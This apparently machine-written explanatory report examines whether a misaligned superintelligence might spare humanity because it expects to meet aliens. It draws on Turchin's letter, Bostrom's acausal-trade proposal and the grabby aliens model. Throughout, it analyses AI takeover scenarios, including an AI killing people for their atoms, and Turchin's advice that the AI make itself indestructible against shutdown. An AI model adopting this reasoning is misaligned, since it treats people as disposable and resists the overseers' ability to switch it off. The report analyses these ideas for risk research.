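# Would a Misaligned AI Keep Humans Alive Because It Might Meet Aliens?

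## The argument and where it came from

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task. A misaligned AI has goals that its makers did not want it to have. This report is about a misaligned superintelligence that places no value on people for their own sake. Many writers on AI risk think such an AI could wipe humanity out. Far fewer have replied that it might keep people alive if it expected to meet civilizations that arose on other planets. People would then have instrumental value, meaning that keeping them alive would help the AI achieve its other goals.

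The reply's premises come from cosmology, game theory and guesses about how aliens think. Nobody can check most of these premises directly, so it is important to state them exactly.

### Why indifference could be fatal

The expectation of extinction begins with the claim that intelligence and motivation vary independently, and it does not require the AI to be malicious. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that the ability to search for the best plan can serve any goal, so greater intelligence does not guarantee kinder aims. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips.

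Such an AI would still want some things that people need. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, relays an argument by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that certain behaviours, such as acquiring resources and staying in existence, help with almost any goal. An AI that gathers resources with no regard for anyone's safety will eventually want the ones people are using. The survey quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as writing that people are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost, which is whatever the AI could have made from the same matter.

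Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts that people need only a tiny share of the solar system, but argues that this alone would not lead an AI to spare them. A man with $170 billion does not send a stranger $77 merely because he would never miss it. The AI would still need some reason to spare people. One possible reason is that it might meet aliens.

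Besides wanting matter and energy, an AI might kill humans because they threaten it. People who have built one superintelligence might switch it off or build another with different goals. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) names "risks and resources" as the two main arguments for killing humanity and thinks both apply mainly in the early stages of an AI's rise. He estimates that while people can still stop the AI, it has about a billion times more to lose from a shutdown than from forgoing the atoms in human bodies. He advises the AI to make itself indestructible instead, because an attempt at mass killing would provoke the resistance it is trying to prevent.

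Timing is a problem for any argument from aliens. An AI's incentive to kill humans would be strongest at the start, perhaps within the first years, while it would meet aliens much later. If it killed everyone early, no humans would be left by the time they became useful.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay, disputes that extinction is the likely result. It argues that humanity will probably survive without any real power, and that the remaining risk of extinction falls mostly in the transition, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. But in that scenario humans may survive because AIs value their welfare at least slightly. A misaligned AI as defined above doesn't value it at all, so it would need some use for people to keep them alive.

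### The two arguments

Two proposals about what they could be useful for recur in this literature.

According to the good-conduct argument, the AI will at some point meet an alien civilization strong enough to help or harm it, and the aliens will have to decide how far to trust it. They will be able to find out how it treated the weaker species that built it, and they will take good treatment as evidence of how it would treat them. The AI will therefore get better terms if its creators are still alive and well.

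According to the alien-model argument, an AI would want to predict how aliens are likely to behave before it meets any, and humanity is its only example of an evolved species that developed advanced technology. Studying living people would improve its predictions in ways that records, simulations and other substitutes could not, so the AI would lose information it might later need if it destroyed humanity.

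Both arguments require at least a serious chance that the AI will meet aliens. That chance depends on how common expanding civilizations are and how far apart they start, which the grabby aliens model (a statistical model of civilizations that spread quickly and visibly) is meant to estimate. The good-conduct argument also fails if aliens cannot verify what happened on Earth, or can verify it but do not care. The alien-model argument avoids both problems, because it would work even if the aliens never learned that humans had existed. But once the AI has learned whatever living people can teach it about evolved minds, this argument gives it no further reason to keep them alive, whereas the good-conduct argument gives it a reason to do so until the aliens arrive.

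Neither argument implies that people would have pleasant lives. The good-conduct argument comes closer, since aliens might consider people's living conditions as well as their survival. A research population kept in poor conditions could satisfy the alien-model argument.

### A short history

The literature is small and informal, and most of it consists of forum posts or letters addressed to a future AI. The texts contain arguments but very little evidence, and none reports an experiment.

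Turchin describes an early open letter to future AIs, which J. Storrs Hall wrote as the preface to a 2007 book on machine conscience. Hall urged AIs to keep the consciences people had given them, because a conscience would help them cooperate with other AIs. In Turchin's account, the letter already contains the idea that decent behaviour is useful among powerful strangers, though it doesn't mention aliens. In the same year, Rolf Nelson made a public promise to deter a rogue AI. If people ever built a friendly AI, Nelson would have it simulate possible rogue AIs and switch off any copy that destroyed its simulated humanity. A real rogue AI couldn't tell whether it was one of the copies, so it would have a reason to hold back.

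The alien-model argument appears in a 2012 comment on the forum LessWrong. Kaj Sotala was then collecting material for the survey he later published with Yampolskiy. In *Wanted: "The AIs Will Need Humans" Arguments* (Sotala, 2012), he asked readers for more arguments that AIs will always need something only people have. He had only two sources, one of them Samuel Butler, who argued in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce. Sotala wanted arguments that killing humanity would mean losing something essentially irreplaceable, so he set aside the familiar economic argument that AIs would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them.

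One commenter answered that a broad range of superintelligences would preserve their history and run historical simulations, and that many would study their own origins intensely to understand the aliens they might meet. This is the alien-model argument in brief, but it has a gap, because an AI can preserve its history and simulate its past without keeping anyone alive. Another commenter reported the novelist Vernor Vinge's remark that people might serve as a backup system, since they would eventually build advanced machines again if all the existing ones disappeared. A third pointed out that an AI's needing humans doesn't guarantee a good outcome for them.

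In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), a working paper for AI designers, Bostrom asks what they could do if they did not know how to give an AI good values. He suggests giving it a goal that it cannot achieve alone but that AIs elsewhere could achieve with few resources. For example, it might want each Hubble volume (very roughly, a region the size of the observable universe) to contain a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte data file. Alien AIs would make cookies, and in return the AI on Earth would let their wishes influence what it did locally. Some of those alien AIs might care about the biological species that build superintelligences, in which case some of that influence would go towards helping people.

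Each party to this bargain acts on its prediction of what the other will do, and the two never meet or communicate. This is called acausal trade.

Bostrom's arithmetic shows why so many writers think a weak motive could be enough. Leaving out a small correction term, the AI's utility is U = U₁(1 + γU₂), where U₁ measures its main goal, U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that have built a cookie, and γ is a weight, which Bostrom sets at 0.1. Suppose the main goal is paperclips, the number of paperclips grows in proportion to the galaxies used, and the AI controls 100 billion galaxies. If another 1% of alien AIs build cookies, U rises by about 0.1%, so the AI should be willing to give up as many as 100 million galaxies to bring that about. (Bostrom's figure is a billion, which seems to be too high by a factor of ten.) Suppose also that the alien AIs get 1% of those galaxies, only 1% of them have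 any human-friendly values, and those values carry 1% of the weight in their decisions. People would then get one millionth of what the AI gave up, which is a hundred galaxies, or a thousand using Bostrom's figure.

Human needs are small on this scale. That intuition also applies to the arguments about real encounters, but Bostrom's mechanism does not. His AI cares about cookies because its designers arranged for it to, and he concedes that acausal trade might not be profitable for a plain paperclip maximizer.

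Turchin's letter, whose version 0.79 dates from September 2021, is the most exhaustive text of its kind. It collects around 40 arguments for sparing humanity. Turchin compares most of them to Pascal's wager because they rest on small probabilities of very large gains or losses, and he puts the chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1%. Several of the arguments involve aliens. Simulations of the human past could help an AI work out what kinds of alien AI to expect, and Turchin warns that killing people early might make such simulations harder to run. The AI could also trade information about humans to alien AIs, or sell the humans themselves to a benevolent one. Distant observers, including aliens, might also judge the AI's trustworthiness by how it treats people. Turchin puts this last idea in a chapter on acausal deals, but it works equally well as an ordinary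 practical reason if the observers eventually turn up.

He addresses the letter mainly to what he calls a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He admits that a superintelligence could work all of this out unaided. Discussions of such letters tend to conflate two questions: whether a letter could change an AI's mind, and whether the reasoning in it is correct. If the reasoning is correct, a sufficiently capable AI would arrive at it with or without a letter. Only the second question bears on whether the prospect of aliens gives an AI a reason to spare anyone.

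Since then, letter-writers and forum posters have developed the good-conduct argument at greater length, and some have combined it with models of how civilizations spread through space. *Epistle to the Successor* (2025), which reworks an earlier open letter from LessWrong, asks advanced AIs to be "nice" to Earth-based life and invites discussion of whether AIs would find such arguments intelligible.

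### Causal reasons and the other kinds

A causal reason to act is based on the act's effects. If an alien fleet reaches Earth and offers the AI a treaty only because it finds people living there, then sparing people caused the treaty. Nelson's threat belongs with the simulation arguments, in which the AI spares people because its whole world might be a test, whether or not aliens exist. Bostrom's cookies are an example of acausal trade, in which the AI acts on a correlation between its own choices and those of minds it will never contact. An AI might give simulation and acausal trade more weight than the possible results of a real encounter, or it might ignore them. They raise separate problems in decision theory, and the good-conduct and alien-model arguments have to succeed or fail without them.

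### When preservation would pay

Turchin writes the AI's decision as a sum. He adds the value of satisfying whoever might be running a simulation, of keeping acausal bargains, and of any other use the AI has for people. He subtracts the value of permanently removing the danger people pose and the value of their atoms and habitat. People survive only if the total always stays above zero, because the AI can reconsider at any time. Killing them is the only choice it cannot reverse, so it has some reason to wait while it is unsure of the total.

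Removing the simulation and acausal terms, and counting only the uses people would have at a meeting with aliens, leaves a simple condition. Preservation pays if

p × g > c

where p is the probability that a relevant encounter ever happens, g is how much better the encounter goes for the AI because it kept people alive, and c is the cost of keeping them until then, with all the quantities measured by the AI's own goals. To take invented numbers, suppose p is one in a million and g is worth a thousandth of everything the AI hopes to achieve. It should then be willing to spend up to a billionth of its total prospects on keeping people alive.

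A billionth of a superintelligence's prospects could be a great deal by human standards, but two details make the argument harder to win than that suggests. First, c covers the whole wait, including the dangerous early period when people might still build a rival. Second, g is the difference between the outcome if the AI keeps people alive throughout and the best outcome it could get without doing so. An AI that could regrow a convincing human population from stored genomes a century before the meeting might gain almost nothing by keeping one alive until then.

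## How far away and how late: the grabby aliens model

The economist Robin Hanson, with Martin and colleagues, built the grabby aliens model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) from three observable facts: the history of life on Earth, the present age of the universe, and the absence of visible aliens in the sky.

A grabby civilization expands quickly in every direction, visibly changes the space it holds, stops other civilizations from arising there, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. A quiet civilization does not expand in this way and is hard to see. A grabby civilization need not be biological, so a misaligned AI that spread from Earth to other galaxies would be one.

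### Hard steps and the power law

The model starts from a 1983 argument by the physicist Brandon Carter. Before a planet can produce a technological species, evolution must complete a series of transitions, such as the origin of life and the origin of complex cells. A hard step is a transition whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. Most planets never complete the hard steps. Carter asked how the chance of completing all of them depends on the time available.

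Take one step that has the same small chance of happening each year, with an expected wait of a years. If the planet stays habitable for T years, and T is much smaller than a, the chance that the step happens in time is about T/a. Now add another hard step that can begin only after this one. It gets whatever time is left over, and summing over all the moments at which the earlier step might have happened gives a chance of T²/(2a₁a₂). For n hard steps the chance is approximately

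Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

The number of hard steps sets the exponent in Tⁿ, while their difficulty affects only the constant in front. With six hard steps, doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely.

Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, because a cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations before it turns cancerous. They have confirmed that the timing of the disease follows the power law, which is good evidence that the formula works where its assumptions hold, but not that evolution meets those assumptions.

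In the model, each hard step takes about T/(n + 1) years on average on the few planets that succeed, however difficult the step is, and about the same amount of habitable time is left after the last one. If a step has an expected wait of a trillion years, it can happen on a planet that lasts five billion years only if it happens much sooner than expected.

Hanson and colleagues use this spacing to estimate the number of hard steps on Earth. They take Earth's habitable window to be about 5.4 billion years. About 1.1 billion years remain before complex life becomes impossible, and setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives n = 3.9. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and the same calculation with 0.4 gives n = 12.5. They use 6 as a middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible. This estimate is rough. Long delays that were not hard steps would lower it, and hard steps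 that life passed elsewhere before reaching Earth would raise it.

### Why humanity looks early

About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, and the smallest last roughly two thousand times as long. Under the power law with six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. If planets around small stars stay habitable for anything close to their stars' lifetimes, nearly all civilizations should appear around those stars, far in the future.

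To put a number on this, the authors add up the contributions of stars that form at different dates. The rate at which advanced life appears at time t after the Big Bang is

α(t) = q ∫ (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ ρ(b) [H(L) − H(t − b)] db

Here b is the date a star forms, and ρ(b) is the rate at which suitable stars form at that date. The term (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ is the hard-steps law expressed as a rate. H describes how long planets stay habitable, and L is the longest that any planet suitable for advanced life can last, so the bracket measures how many planets of age t − b are still habitable. The constant q makes the total equal one.

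If the maximum planet lifetime, L, is above a trillion years, and small stars are as suitable as large ones, today's date falls in the earliest 1% of arrivals whatever the other parameters are. A smaller L makes humanity's arrival less unusually early, but with six hard steps and an L of 10 billion years, it still falls in about the earliest tenth.

The grabby aliens model explains why we appeared so early by giving civilizations a deadline, since new ones can arise only in space that grabby civilizations haven't filled. If the universe fills up fairly soon, planets that would have produced life a trillion years from now never will. The calculation above misses this because it assumes that a civilization in one place has no effect on whether others arise elsewhere. Among civilizations that arise before the deadline, a starting date 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang is unremarkable. This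 explanation works for any kind of life, whereas the main alternative, that planets around small stars are uninhabitable, tends to assume that life elsewhere needs conditions like Earth's.

### The three parameters

The full model is short. In each small region of space, perhaps the size of a galaxy, the chance that a grabby civilization has started by time t is

F(t) = (t/k)ⁿ

so the appearance rate is (n/k)(t/k)ⁿ⁻¹. The rate drops to zero once another civilization's expansion reaches the region. Each civilization grows at speed s in all directions until it meets a neighbour. The model therefore has three parameters:

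- The power n comes from the count of hard steps. Hanson and colleagues use the same central value of 6 for whole galaxies as for planets, although they show that the power for a galaxy tends to be somewhat higher.
- The constant k sets the timescale, and it comes from the present date. The authors assume that humanity might give rise to a grabby civilization within about ten million years, and that its place in the order of starting dates is equally likely to be anywhere from first to last. Humanity does not actually have to expand for its date to count.
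- The speed s comes from the empty sky. If grabby civilizations expanded slowly, many of them would be visible from Earth as regions far larger than the full moon. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after the light that reveals them, so most places that could see one have already lost the chance to start a civilization of their own. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the empty sky badly, and the authors conclude that the true figure is over half.

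Because the model uses the present date to fix k, its agreement with that date is not a successful prediction. The date is also the puzzle that the deadline is supposed to solve, so the case that grabby civilizations exist at all rests mostly on how puzzling the date is without the deadline.

### When a meeting would happen

With these inputs, grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the volume of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, assuming civilizations stop where they meet and keep what they have. A civilization that started from Earth would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

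That last range assumes that Earth's civilization expands. The simulations give separate times for when the two expanding frontiers would collide and when the other civilization would reach Earth if nobody went out to meet it. In time adjusted to remove the expansion of the universe, the collision comes exactly halfway between Earth's starting date and the arrival date, so staying home doubles the wait. In ordinary years, the wait slightly more than doubles under the approximation used in most of the paper, where ordinary time grows as the cube of the adjusted time.

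The paper gives detailed figures for two scenarios. The table shows the middle half of its results for an expanding civilization, and the waits calculated from the conversion if Earth's civilization stays put.

| | n = 6, half the speed of light | n = 12, three quarters of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's civilization expands | 0.49 to 2.2 billion years | 0.19 to 0.88 billion years |
| Earth's civilization stays put | about 1.0 to 4.7 billion years | about 0.4 to 1.8 billion years |

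An AI that wants resources would presumably expand, so the upper row applies. An AI that stayed in the solar system would wait longer to meet aliens, and would then face a civilization that controlled perhaps a million galaxies.

Early meetings are possible but unlikely. The chance of having met anyone reaches 1% after 19 million years in the slower scenario and after 6 million in the faster one. Even 6 million years is vastly longer than the early period in which people could threaten an AI. The long end of the range is less reliable than the short end, because long waits tend to occur when humanity is among the first grabby civilizations to start, and a simple power law fits the more detailed calculation worst in those cases.

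The model also doesn't cover what happens after contact. Hanson and colleagues assume nothing about whether civilizations that meet will fight or settle on a peaceful border. Their results can help estimate p, the probability of an encounter, and the length of the wait, but not g, the amount an AI could gain by having kept people alive.

### How far away that is

The number of galaxies per civilization implies a typical distance between civilizations. The paper gives the present density of galaxies as about 70 million per cubic gigaparsec, where a gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light years. Suppose each civilization ends up with a million galaxies, which is within the paper's range and close to the figure Hanson usually quotes.

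A million galaxies at that density fill 1/70 of a cubic gigaparsec, or a cube about 0.24 gigaparsecs (790 million light years) on each side. If civilizations start about that far apart, the border between an AI from Earth and its nearest neighbour would be around 400 million light years away. Ignoring cosmic expansion, the AI would take about 800 million years to get there at half the speed of light, which is within the range in the table. They would meet sooner if the neighbour had already started expanding.

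By the same arithmetic, civilizations would be about 370 million light years apart if there were one per 100,000 galaxies, and about 2.5 billion light years apart if there were one per 30 million galaxies. The distances vary much less than the galaxy counts because distance grows with the cube root of the count.

Most of the galaxies counted here are small. The density includes every galaxy above a million solar masses, and the average one has about 100 million stars, a thousandth of the number in the Milky Way. A million of them contain about as many stars as a thousand Milky Ways. That is still an immense territory, and people on Earth would be very far from where the meeting took place.

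### Whether there were any hard steps

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (*Science Advances*, February 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) challenge the model's basic premise by proposing that there were no hard steps.

Carter had noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. He reasoned that if intelligent life normally takes much less time than that to evolve, people should find themselves on a much younger Earth, and he could think of nothing that would have delayed evolution. He concluded that intelligent life normally takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that Earth was a lucky exception.

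Mills and colleagues think Earth's environment delayed evolution, and their main example is oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53–59% of the present oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about 400 million years, so humans could not have lived during the first 91% of Earth's history, however fast evolution went. Open fires need about 88% of the present level. Complex cells and animals needed less oxygen than humans, but even they could not have lived during roughly the first half of Earth's history. On this account, each evolutionary transition happened fairly soon after conditions allowed it.

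They also have to explain why transitions such as the origin of complex cells seem to have happened only once, which is the usual reason for thinking them improbable. The first lineage to make a transition may have taken over the niche and kept others from making it. A lineage can also destroy the conditions it arose in, as photosynthetic life did when it filled the atmosphere with oxygen and ended the chemistry that life began from. Or a transition may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out and leaving no trace. A small amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants, and only three known species have them. If the same thing had happened a billion years earlier and the lineage had then died out, nobody would know about it.

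The authors do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, only to have produced a testable rival.

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson concedes that any particular transition might have been waiting for the right environment, but he argues that the environmental account makes the overall pattern look like a coincidence. The gaps between the major transitions are similar in length to each other and to the time Earth has left, a pattern that hard steps would produce automatically. Mills and colleagues calculate that the gaps between the five most popular candidates average 0.84 billion years, with the longest only two or three times the shortest, and they accept that this is what we should expect under the hard-steps model. This supports Hanson's argument, though five events are a small sample, and nobody is sure that they are the right five.

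He also asks why we see no aliens. If human-level life is common on old Earth-like planets, something must stop nearly all of it from becoming visible across space. That obstacle would have to lie between humanity's present stage and interstellar expansion, and he complains that the paper does not discuss what it might be.

The objection could make the first meeting either later or earlier. Fewer hard steps mean a lower n, which spreads out the starting dates, gives each civilization more galaxies, and delays the first meeting with a grabby neighbour. But if Mills and colleagues are right, an expanding AI might find quiet civilizations much sooner inside the Milky Way, which even slow ships could cross in about 100 million years. A civilization that had never left its own star would often be unable to reward or punish the AI, so meeting one would do little to strengthen the good-conduct argument.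 It might even weaken the alien-model argument, since the AI would soon have other evolved species to study.

Telescopes may eventually settle part of this. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets if Mills and colleagues are right, and rare if the evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step. Meanwhile, theorists are still proposing bottlenecks, such as the genetic code and symbolic language in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026).

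### Whether small stars can host life

The claim that humanity is early depends heavily on red dwarfs, also called M dwarfs, which are small, dim and long-lived stars. If their planets cannot support advanced life, later civilizations could not appear during most of the trillions of years included in the calculation.

The astronomer David Kipping has pressed this objection hardest. In *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (2021), he asks why people orbit a yellow star when red dwarfs are so much more common and last so much longer. He finds that humanity's position is a 1-in-100 outlier unless intelligent life arises quickly and almost surely wherever it can. One way to avoid that conclusion is to deny that red dwarfs host creatures like us, as *Solar Hegemony* (2025) does. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf saw less of a puzzle in *Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star*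 (2017), calculating that humanity's place around a Sun-like star might be a slight statistical anomaly of a kind that should occur regularly.

Planets close to a red dwarf may keep one face permanently towards the star, suffer violent flares, or lose their atmospheres early. Hanson, replying to Kipping in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, agrees that these are obstacles but thinks ocean worlds, which seem to be common, would escape most of them. The 2021 paper had also tested a milder version of the objection by favouring large stars in proportion to the cube of their mass, and humanity still looked early. Small stars would have to be ruled out almost entirely to remove the puzzle.

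Tristan Cook, who replicated and extended the model, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argued that many hard steps and very long-lived planets are incompatible, given that humanity appeared on a planet only 4.5 billion years old. In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson answers that they are incompatible only if there is no deadline. Without one, a planet that lasts 4,000 times as long is 4,000 times as likely to produce a civilization even if there is just one hard step, so finding oneself on a short-lived planet is strong evidence that long-lived ones don't produce civilizations. With a deadline, the extra time doesn't help, so finding oneself on a short-lived planet is no longer such evidence. Hanson accepts that few hard steps or short-lived planets would also explain humanity's date.

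This concession greatly weakens the model's prediction of a meeting. If red dwarfs are barren, the chance of humanity appearing this early may be at least one in ten, and a coincidence of that size is weak evidence that aliens already hold nearly half the universe. Grabby civilizations could still exist, but our early date would no longer show that they are common enough to fill space soon. We should then expect any meeting to come later, and it might never happen.

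Kipping thinks that expansion "just doesn't happen for some reason". Hanson finds this hard to believe, because it requires that almost none of an enormous number of intelligent species ever spread. He thinks this unlikely because interstellar colonization looks physically possible and the pressures favouring it are familiar from biology and economics. If Kipping is right, an AI expanding from Earth would be a very rare exception and might never meet an equal.

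### Whether humanity is a typical sample

The model treats humanity's date as a random draw from the starting dates of civilizations. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, argues that this reasoning undermines itself. If grabby civilizations fill the universe, most observers who ever exist will presumably live inside them. If it is suspicious that humans do not orbit a red dwarf, it should be just as suspicious that they do not live in a grabby civilization.

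The natural defence is that the model compares places where civilizations begin, not individual observers, and by definition excludes anyone who arises in territory a grabby civilization already holds. Barta anticipates this defence and argues that if we can exclude grabby observers because we know we aren't among them, we can exclude observers around red dwarfs for the same reason, and then humanity isn't early.

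Barta also considers whether grabby civilizations might contain hardly any observers, for example because robots do the expanding or because the expanding systems aren't conscious. Either would remove the paradox. He finds the robot version implausible, since a civilization that large would need only a tiny rate of reproduction to outnumber everyone else. But a grabby civilization with hardly any observers seems less implausible than he suggests if unconscious AIs replace their makers.

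His objection weakens the use of humanity's date to argue that grabby civilizations exist more than its use to estimate k. The argument that they exist depends on humanity being surprisingly early, and whether it is early depends on the comparison class. If grabby civilizations do exist, it is reasonable to estimate k by comparing humanity's date with other starting dates, because an AI about to leave Earth would want to know how its own starting date compares with the others. Someone who rejects the sampling assumption entirely has no estimate of k, and the meeting could then come much sooner than the published range, much later, or never.

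### Whether expansion would be fast and visible

Kipping also argues that near-light speeds make the theory impossible to test, because nobody could see such aliens coming. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb objects that these speeds would need unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson replies that people will learn from their own engineering how fast travel can be, long before they meet any aliens, and that promising designs already exist for travel at 15% of the speed of light. He adds that the high speed is inferred from the empty sky, and that Loeb mistakes it for an assumption.

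Slower expansion would change how far away a meeting happens more than when it happens. In the model, halving the speed halves the distance between civilizations but leaves the pattern of starting and meeting times unchanged, because slower neighbours must be closer together to fill the universe by the same time. The shorter waits in the right-hand column of the table therefore come mainly from the higher power. Cutting the speed from half to a tenth of the speed of light would shrink a spacing of 790 million light years to about 160 million, and each civilization would end up with less than a hundredth as many galaxies.

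If aliens expanded slowly, people should be able to see them. At a tenth of the speed of light, nearly every civilization in the simulations can already see others when it starts. Slow aliens fit the evidence only if their territory looks much like empty space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes something similar, arguing that the lack of visible galaxy-wide engineering does not rule out quiet expansion by machines. A critic quoted in *Controlling for a thinker's big idea* objects that expanding civilizations might generally be hard to see, which the basic model excludes. A reply there, which refers to "our main paper", points out that the paper allows for very many quiet civilizations and also considers alien territory that astronomers have not yet recognised.

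The reply only partly answers the objection. The quiet civilizations in the paper are mostly ones that never expand. For alien territory that people haven't recognised, the paper still assumes they would notice if they were living inside it. If that is right, the model still works without its estimate of expansion speed, the estimated meeting time stays roughly the same, and astronomers might find the edges of alien territory as faint circular arcs across the sky. But if an expansion could pass through the solar system unnoticed, we could not infer how near the aliens are from the empty sky or from when humanity appeared, and an AI on Earth might already have alien neighbours.

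## Other estimates, and the possibility of observers already nearby

The grabby aliens model uses the date when humanity appeared to estimate how common expanding civilizations are. Another approach uses biology to estimate how likely life and intelligence are to arise on a planet. The second approach makes it much more plausible that an AI would never meet aliens.

### The Fermi paradox and the trouble with best guesses

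In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that intelligent life is common and the lack of any sign of it. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that a technological species would need 1 to 100 million years to spread through the galaxy. The galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old, so a species that started early could have filled it many times over.

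The usual way to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, N, is the Drake equation:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the fraction with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three factors are the fraction of those planets where life develops, the fraction of planets with life where intelligence develops, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilization stays detectable.

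Most people who use the equation enter a single best guess for each factor. The economist Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate of about 36 communicating civilizations in the Milky Way and considers it almost impossible that humanity is alone in the universe. If 36 were the expected number, the chance of the galaxy having none would be e⁻³⁶, or about one in four quadrillion.

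In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that this kind of confidence is an artefact of the method. In their toy example, the chance of a civilization arising at a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, so the best guess for the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny. The calculation from best guesses leaves those cases out.

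They then did the same with the real equation, first by randomly recombining published guesses for each factor. The median result was 100 civilizations in the galaxy, but there was a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they instead used their own judgement of the scientific uncertainties, those chances rose to 52% and 38%.

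Most of the increase comes from uncertainty about the origin of life. Nobody knows how complex the first self-copying chemistry had to be, and the expected wait for it to form by chance grows exponentially with its complexity, so modest uncertainty about complexity becomes enormous uncertainty about the rate at which life begins. The paper represents uncertainty about this rate with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

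That width nearly determines the result. Naudé cites counts that add up to roughly 10²¹ rocky planets in the universe. A curve as wide as the one Sandberg and colleagues used puts about a third of its weight below one origin of life per 10²¹ planets. With a standard deviation of 10 orders of magnitude, the share would be about 2%. Sandberg and colleagues think the true uncertainty is even wider than the one they used, and they may be right. But the 38% mostly reflects present ignorance of chemistry. A superintelligence could presumably reduce that ignorance, though it might not have done so by the time it decided what to do about people.

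None of these figures yet accounts for the fact that people have seen no aliens. How much that should change the figures depends on what you think people would have seen if aliens were there.

| Evidence | Chance of being alone in the galaxy | Chance of being alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
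| No galaxy-wide engineering in 100,000 surveyed galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

An AI that planned to expand would have good reason to use the bottom row. It would already believe that interstellar settlement is possible, so it should treat the absence of settlers as evidence about whether other civilizations exist. It would then assign about a 15% chance to the grabby aliens scenario, in which there are no other civilizations in the Milky Way but there are some in other galaxies.

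This is not quite p, the probability of a relevant encounter. The Drake equation counts civilizations that are detectable now. More could arise later, which would raise p, and some existing ones might be out of reach, which would lower it.

*The Sustainability Solution* instead explains the silence by suggesting that civilizations may be unable to keep growing exponentially. If so, aliens could be fairly common and still rarely travel far. Sandberg and colleagues object, much as Hanson did to Kipping, that such explanations only work if they apply to almost every civilization. Even if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves before spreading, the remaining 1% could fill the galaxy.

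### What humanity can infer from its own existence

Tristan Cook replicated the grabby aliens model and, from the same evidence, got very different chances of meeting aliens depending on which of two rules he used to reason from our own existence.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should reason as if you were a random draw from all possible observers. This favours theories on which there are many observers like you. If two theories start out equally likely, but the first implies a thousand times as many civilizations like ours as the second, SIA favours the first by a thousand to one.

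Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group. Only the share of the group that resembles you matters, not the group's size. If one civilization in ten looks like ours on one theory and one in a thousand does on another, SSA favours the first theory by a hundred to one.

Cook ran the calculation from three sets of starting assumptions. The middle set was meant to resemble the estimates of Sandberg and colleagues. It gave roughly even odds that fewer than one civilization arises, on average, in a region the size of the observable universe. He then accounted for when humanity appeared, the age of its planet and the absence of visible grabby civilizations. Under SIA, the chance of being alone in the observable universe fell below 0.1% from all three starting points. Under SSA, with civilizations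 that haven't become grabby as the comparison group, it was 64%, 85% and 92%.

So p could be close to 1 or around 0.15. The second figure matches the one in the bottom row of the table, but the two aren't independent, because Cook modelled his middle assumptions on the earlier paper.

SIA favors a crowded universe, but only up to a point, because too many early grabby civilizations would have prevented humanity from arising. In one world that fits the evidence especially well, about 7,000 grabby civilizations arise in each region the size of the observable universe. They already hold 22% of space, and the first would become visible from Earth about 1.5 billion years from now. This is close to what Hanson's paper describes. Cook notes that his SIA result also agrees with earlier work by Jay Olson and Toby Ord.

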